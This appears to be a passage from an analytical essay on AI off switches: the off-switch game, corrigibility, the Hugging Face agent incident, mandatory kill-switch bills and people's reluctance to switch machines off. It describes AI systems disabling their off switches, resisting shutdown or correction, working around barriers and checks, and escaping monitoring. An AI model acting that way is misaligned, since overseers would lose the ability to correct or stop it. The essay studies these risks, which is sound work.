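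Russell made this point in an online exchange after the article appeared. He described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. The best solution includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person would switch the robot off, even though nobody programmed the robot to hate people or love power.

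Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on its way to the kitchen, and that it otherwise always succeeds. It delivers the coffee 99% of the time if it leaves its off switch alone, and every time if it disables the switch first. A robot whose only goal is to deliver the coffee will therefore disable the switch, provided that it incurs no penalty for doing so.

Zador objected that disabling the switch could backfire, because people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that he had only described the best action in the problem as he had defined it. He is right, and the example does refute the idea that self-protection has to be built in separately. But it doesn't show how often resistance would help a robot in a real kitchen. If disabling the switch carried a 2% chance that the owner would notice and return the robot to the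 shop, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone. By the same means-to-ends reasoning, a weak machine among watchful people may have an excellent reason to cooperate. That reason would disappear if the machine could disable the switch unnoticed.

LeCun also argued that a limited task gives a machine only a limited reason to resist shutdown, since a robot that has delivered the coffee has no further reason to stay on. He added that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, or to leave themselves no way to correct the goal later, and compared this to building cars without brakes.

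The reply about limited tasks does narrow Omohundro's argument, but it helps less when an office tells its mail program to "keep on top of the complaints", because that task never ends. As for stupidity, Russell pointed out that Facebook gave its software the goal of getting people to click and later had to change it. LeCun saw this as an example of how companies correct their mistakes. Both readings seem fair. Capable people did choose a bad goal, and they could replace it partly because the software did nothing to stop them, whereas the machines Omohundro describes might try to prevent such a change.

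Russell's position is close to the tool view in that he traces a machine's purposes to people. He writes in *If We Succeed* that the harmful goals will be "ones that we ourselves have inserted", and that we needn't suppose some emergent consciousness with purposes of its own. Rehak, who holds that software has no agency because people set its purposes, could accept this. But on Russell's account, people can't be sure that a machine will let them take back a goal just because they gave it that goal.

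### The off-switch game

Three years before the exchange with Zador and LeCun, Russell and three colleagues had asked what kind of goal would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set up a game between a person and a robot. The robot aims only at what is good for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It has thought of an action, and it moves first. It can:

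- carry out the action without giving the person a chance to stop it;
- switch itself off;
- tell the person what it proposes and wait, so that the person can either allow the action or switch the robot off.

The action's value to the person is *U*, which may be negative, and switching off has value 0. If the robot simply acts, the expected value is E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the robot thinks possible. If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. The result is the larger of *U* and 0, so the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average can't be less than E[*U*] or 0. Deferring to such a person is therefore never worse on average than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could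 be either good or bad.

Suppose the office's mail program has drafted a letter offering refunds to unhappy customers. The program estimates a 0.9 chance that the letter would be worth +10 to the office and a 0.1 chance that it would be worth −20.

| Choice | If the letter is worth +10 | If the letter is worth −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
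| Defer to a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to a person who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 9 − 11*e* |

Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 2 more than sending the letter without asking, because it avoids a loss of 20 in one case out of ten. In the last row, the person has the same probability *e* of stopping a good letter as of allowing a bad one. The average value of deferring is then 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e*, or 9 − 11*e*, which falls below 7 once *e* exceeds 2/11, about 18%. If the program's estimate of *e* is higher than that, it calculates a better average from sending the letter without asking.

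If a person decides whether to switch the robot off by tossing a coin, they are wrong half the time, and deferring to them is worth only 3.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to lightning, which may also switch a robot off but provides no information about whether its plan was good. The robot has a reason to preserve the switch only because the person knows something it doesn't.

If the program is certain that the letter is worth +10, it has no reason to accept correction. Asking a perfect judge would also yield 10, and asking a person who sometimes makes mistakes would yield less on average.

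Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/β</sup>), where *e* is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how erratic the person is. With β at 5, the person would stop the good letter about 12% of the time and allow the bad one about 2% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 7.9, so the program would still ask. With β at 10, deferring is worth about 6.3, so the program would send the letter without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* extends the result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

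Sometimes a machine ought to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red button that stops the car, since the car can judge better than the child when to stop. This is sensible, but it leaves the machine to estimate who is fit to switch it off. An AI system that became much better than its operators at judging letters, or at any other task, might correctly conclude that they make too many mistakes for it to defer to them.

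Learning has a similar effect. Suppose after a year of answering letters the program puts the chance of a good letter at 0.99. Sending it is now worth 9.7, and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the program will stop deferring if it expects the staff to err more than about 2% of the time. If its beliefs are accurate, the office benefits. Designers can't avoid the problem by keeping the program very unsure, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much doubt also makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide for itself.

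### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

People most need to be able to switch off a machine when it is wrong about what they want. Ryan Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot in the off-switch game can lose its incentive to allow shutdown in this case. The incentive depends on the robot treating the truth about what people want as possible. If a programming error leaves it certain that an action can only be good, an order to stop won't change that assessment.

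Carey's example has a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ, but a correctly programmed robot can learn it from her orders. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky option even when she tells it to choose the safe one. Shutting down is worth 0 by its calculation, so it carries on if she then tells it to shut down.

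The disaster happens when the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which is 5% of the time. This contributes an average loss of 2.5, which no strategy of the person's could make up for, because she can gain at most 2. The robot doesn't know it is faulty, and it gives no sign of the fault before its first order.

Carey then supposes that the designers make the robot shut down whenever the person tells it to, regardless of its own judgment. She can now order the safe option first and shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe option and earns 1. A faulty one ignores the first order, then shuts down and earns 0. The average is 0.9, so the override once again makes the game worth playing.

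An override works only if the faulty robot can't avoid the stage at which it applies. Otherwise the robot will bypass that stage, since shutting down would forfeit what it takes to be a large gain. The designers might give it a big reward for shutting down, but then a working robot would shut down too and do nothing useful. They could instead offer exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on, which should make it indifferent between the two. But with one simple version of this scheme, a trivial advantage can still decide what the robot does. For example, it would dismantle the shutdown button if it could put the parts to some slightly profitable use.

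Carey's objection limits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem without contradicting it, because they had left mistaken models for future work. Carey concludes that the theorem is "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He prefers a small, simple module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system is full of mistakes. The system would also need some small incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible, though his paper doesn't provide one.

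The game and Carey's reply describe machines that calculate the value of each action from an explicit formula. Today's AI agents mostly don't work like this. Training shapes a language model's behaviour without anybody writing down *U*, so engineers can't simply insert the right amount of doubt about it. Current models have acted to avoid shutdown in some tests, but Quanta Magazine reports that one of them had instructions to pursue its goal at all costs, so conflicting instructions may explain what it did. A person supplied that instruction, and it is the kind of goal to which Omohundro's argument most clearly applies.

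The scaffolding around a language model gives engineers a natural place for Carey's module. A short piece of code can stop passing the model's output to any tool, whatever the output is. It is harder to ensure that the agent doesn't find a way around the code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to get past a scoring check that didn't exist. They treated a barrier as one more problem to solve, as Omohundro had predicted of systems that pursue goals, though they weren't trying to avoid shutdown.

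## Whether people can and will switch a system off

People may need a machine too much to switch it off, even if it doesn't resist. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country, contains a famous early version of this argument. The narrator gets into trouble for carrying a watch and learns that the Erewhonians destroyed most of their machines centuries earlier because of a treatise called "The Book of the Machines".

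The treatise's writer feared that machines might one day become conscious, since they were developing far faster than animals ever had. His other argument, that people depended on machines, doesn't require machines to be conscious. Huge numbers of people already spent their lives tending machines, and he thought the human race would die out in six weeks if every machine vanished at once, along with the knowledge of how to make more. He therefore wanted to destroy only the machines people could do without, before they came to need those too.

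In a later preface, Butler traced the novel back to "Darwin among the Machines", an article he had published under a false name in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. In the article, he wrote that if people thought a war against the machines was impossible, "this at once proves that the mischief is already done".

The six weeks show that people can't live without any machines at all, which for Butler include knives and clothes, but not that they can't give up a particular machine. In Butler's story, the Erewhonians gave up everything invented in the previous 271 years, after long arguments about whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen used. But a civil war over the machines killed half the population.

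Price is one of four conditions that people have to meet before they can stop a system that is doing harm:

- somebody notices in time;
- there is one plug, and the people who want to pull it control it;
- they can bear the cost of stopping;
- they are willing to do it.

### Noticing in time

Manufacturers had used certain gases in refrigerators for more than forty years before scientists discovered that the gases threatened the ozone layer. Nobody was hiding the danger, and the refrigerators worked well.

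AI agents may leave people much less time to switch them off. Problems are also harder to notice once an agent is deployed, because its appeal is that nobody has to watch it. If an office's email agent starts sending customers refund promises at midnight, the staff won't find out until they arrive in the morning, or perhaps until the first customer asks for the money.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work on long tasks, which some of the company's staff had been using, failed in new ways that its tests before deployment had missed. The company noticed the problem fairly early, paused access, and used the failures to design better tests. OpenAI explained that persistence helps a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. Only a limited group was using the model, which must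 have made the pause much easier.

OpenAI did worse at stopping the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Weeks earlier, its staff had seen agents exchanging messages without permission, but Hugging Face, not OpenAI, cut them off.

Closer monitoring takes a lot of compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore miss an agent doing something its operators would want to stop.

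### One plug or many

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An AI agent needs that output to choose its next step, although programs it has already started may keep running without it. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident were active for days, and a fast switch would have made little difference until somebody decided to use it.

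OpenAI can do this because it controls the computers on which its models run. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, said that cutting a system off locally is "probably technically trivial", since you "literally unplug a cable", but that stopping it everywhere in the world would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Defenders also have to know where the system is running. Vermeer thought local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far, which counts in favour of the tool view's claim about the off switch.

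Nobody can switch off every copy of a model once its developer has released the weights. The weights are a file that anyone can download, copy and run on their own computers, and the developer can take down the original but can't recall the copies. Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and about a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum. By the time Meta asked websites to remove copies, people all over the world had them, though the model had done nothing to escape.

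A large model still needs expensive hardware, so in principle the authorities could go after the computers instead. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a Georgetown University guide for policymakers, points out that people could interrupt an AI system at many levels, from the chips to the network, and that each level may have a different owner. For example, the owner of a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building, while a network operator can block one address or thousands.

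Which of these to use depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company that runs it may only have to close an account. If an agent has escaped and its operators don't know, several owners may have to act together, and other people are more likely to lose service. Feldgoise and colleagues say that whoever gives the order must first work out where the incident is coming from, how to stop it with the least disruption, and whom to contact. This could take much longer than 35 seconds.

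Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that the default could be reversed, so that each data-centre chip would work only if it received a message from the authorities every minute. People would then not have to track down every computer. But manufacturers would have to build in the mechanism before the trouble started, and a fault in the signal could also stop hospitals' systems. If a program sent the messages automatically, a dangerous system would keep running until somebody noticed and intervened.

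### The cost of stopping

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The outage was accidental, but it gave some idea of what happens when software that many organisations rely on suddenly stops. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that shutting down AI could likewise disrupt everyday work around the world, and that organisations need a plan for it.

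Cost also affects how much evidence people will want before they act. Suppose the office suspects that its mail program has a fault that will cost $100,000 unless somebody switches the program off. If switching it off would cost $10,000, it is worth doing, on average, when the chance of a fault is above 10%. A year later, the people who used to answer the letters have left, and switching the program off would cost $60,000, so the chance has to be above 60%. The switch still works, but the office will sensibly wait for much stronger evidence, which may come too late.

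Joint action, the route to agency on which a person and a thing act as one, mainly threatens the condition that people can and will switch a system off. Butler's novel includes a second writer, who defends machines as extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On this version of the tool view, people would find it hard to give up a machine, as they would an arm, even though they needn't fear that it will rebel. If the staff and the program can answer the letters only together, the staff can no longer answer them once they switch the program off, whether or not the pair was ever an agent.

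*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from dependence to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because they need people. A government that lives on workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy, and a ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire can't rule for long. If AI does most of the work and much of the policing, governments will need people less and have less reason to serve them. Each decision to replace people with AI may still make sense to those who make it, because a firm that keeps slower human staff will lose customers to one that doesn't.

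No AI system has to be hostile, and no single breakthrough is necessary, for people to lose their influence over the institutions that run their lives. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could end in an existential catastrophe. People in that position might still know how to switch every system off, but be unable to get anyone to do it, or to survive if somebody did.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like this one for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption seems doubtful. People who are losing their jobs and political influence can strike, riot or vote for a different government, and any of these could interrupt AI development long before people became powerless. A defender might reply that unrest in one country would only let others get ahead, but that would be true only if the other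 countries avoided similar unrest.

Another objection is that AI might make ordinary people stronger. A citizen with a trustworthy AI adviser could understand a tax law or fight an eviction much better than she can now. That would help her use whatever influence she has, but it wouldn't give the government a new reason to need her, so it only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues. Their argument is mostly about incentives, and there is little direct evidence yet of how strong those incentives will be.

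Dependence also matters less when there is a substitute. Governments could phase out the refrigerator gases because manufacturers could switch to other gases, and nobody had to give up refrigerators. An office that keeps an older program ready, or two people who still know how to answer letters, will be able to switch its system off much more easily.

### Hesitating to switch off a robot

The last condition, willingness, is most at risk when people treat a thing as alive. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested this in *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007). Participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind with help from a cat-faced robot. Depending on the participant, the robot's advice was good or bad and its manner agreeable or disagreeable. The experimenter then asked them to switch it off with a dial, saying this would permanently erase its memory and personality. The robot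 begged them not to, and its voice slowed down as they turned the dial.

On average, participants hesitated for about 35 seconds before switching off the clever, agreeable robot and about 12 seconds before switching off the stupid, disagreeable one. They still switched the clever robot off, but the delay was roughly as long as OpenAI's central system takes to stop a job.

Aike Horstmann and colleagues gave people more of a choice in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interacting persons from switching the robot off?* (2018). They analysed data from 85 people who had planned a week and answered questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot chatted about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. Afterwards, the experimenter told them they could switch it off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot then pleaded to be left on and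 said it was scared.

Of the 43 people who heard the robot plead to be left on, 13 left it on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had not objected. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and others said it had asked them to.

People hesitated longest when the robot had kept to the task and then objected to being switched off. Horstmann and colleagues suggested that the emotional plea didn't fit the impression the robot had made. So part of the delay was probably due to surprise rather than sympathy.

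In both experiments people treated the robot as an agent, although the researchers had written its pleas. The results are weak evidence about emergencies. Nothing bad happened if participants left the robot on, and the words "if you like" practically left the choice to them. Most of the 13 would presumably have switched the robot off if it had been about to drop something on a child. People who treat a machine as alive might even switch it off sooner if they thought it was malicious.

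### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A much larger test of willingness came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company had withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April. Many users protested the model's removal. Some had built their work around GPT-4o and found that the new model didn't suit it, while others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and the company did so within days. Altman also admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

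In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Some of those users protested again, but this time the company went ahead and removed the model on 13 February.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o seems to have helped delay its shutdown by about six months. The model didn't have to do anything to stay on, since its users argued for it and OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to them. But OpenAI could switch it off throughout, and did so twice. That is fairly good evidence for the tool view's claim about the off switch, at least for a model that runs only on computers its developer controls. What would have happened if OpenAI had thought GPT-4o dangerous is harder to say. The company might have ignored the protests, or it might have been slower to conclude that a product people loved was dangerous.

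Companies have their own reasons to hesitate before switching a system off. Vermeer told Hall that the "incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one would be trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts operations and helps competitors. According to The Next Web, only days before OpenAI slowed down in 2026, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, and had pointed to a 186-page report on the risks. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called slowing AI a "collective action problem" in an interview for Inskeep and Al-Waheidi's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). In such a problem, everyone might be better off if they all stopped, but each loses by stopping alone. Companies do sometimes stop alone, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running model, though that model was not yet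 bringing in customers.

### Proposals for mandatory kill switches

The US government has already forced a company to shut down two AI models, without a law made for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government clearly had enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for using it.

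Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day. Lieu's office cites a poll in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) in which 86% of voters supported requiring a kill switch. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

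The fine of $20 million a day is meant to make companies willing to comply with an order. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so defying an order would quickly become ruinous for the smallest of them. A much larger company might find the fine easier to afford.

The bill would also require the Secretary, when writing the detailed rules, to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The company would have to preserve the weights, so a shutdown would not destroy the model.

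The bill does less about control. It would probably not cover a developer that gives its weights away and earns little from them, and no order could recall the copies anyway. It might not even cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which its sponsors cite as a reason for it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that broke in were taking a test. Most of them also ran on a research model, while the bill covers companies that offer the technology to others. An attack on another company's computers is arguably no longer part of a test, but the bill would be better if it settled the question.

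Some of the bill's wording would bother a strict defender of the tool view. The bill treats a system as out of control when it "pursues" a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, and it lists a system concealing its own "intention" as an incident. The wording about goals assumes only goal-directed agency, and it is very broad. An agent that reduced the number of open complaints by closing them unanswered might meet the definition, although any order under the bill would have to be proportionate.

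The opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) attacks the bill and mocks the idea of a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers. Its title overstates the case, but a switch could do serious harm if somebody used it by mistake or a hostile government learned to trigger it. That harm would grow as more things came to depend on AI.

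California is considering a similar requirement. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revives parts of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the proposals under consideration also include placing independent inspectors inside AI companies. Inspectors would help people notice when a system should be switched off.

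Jack Clark told the BBC that many companies, including Anthropic, already have ways to switch their systems off (Anadolu Ajansı, *Anthropic'in kurucu ortağından "acil kapatma düğmesinin" zorunlu hale gelebileceği mesajı*). Constantin (2026) says in *Anthropic's Jack Clark* that lawmakers may need to decide whether every laboratory must have a switch that outsiders can check. A company's assurance is weaker evidence than it might seem, because only a test or an emergency shows whether the switch works.

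*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. But Frazier and Klaassen think lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Those questions are hard because somebody would probably have to answer them before knowing all the facts. Officials who wait for proof may act too late, while those who act on suspicion will sometimes shut down a harmless system that many people rely on.

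The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The headline of Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) gives the argument that Britain would be at the mercy of systems "created in the US" anyway. This is a reasonable doubt about control, since a British order could stop a model running in British data centres but not one running in Virginia. It is a weaker reason to have no switch, because a country that can't stop every dangerous system may still want to be able to stop those on its own soil.
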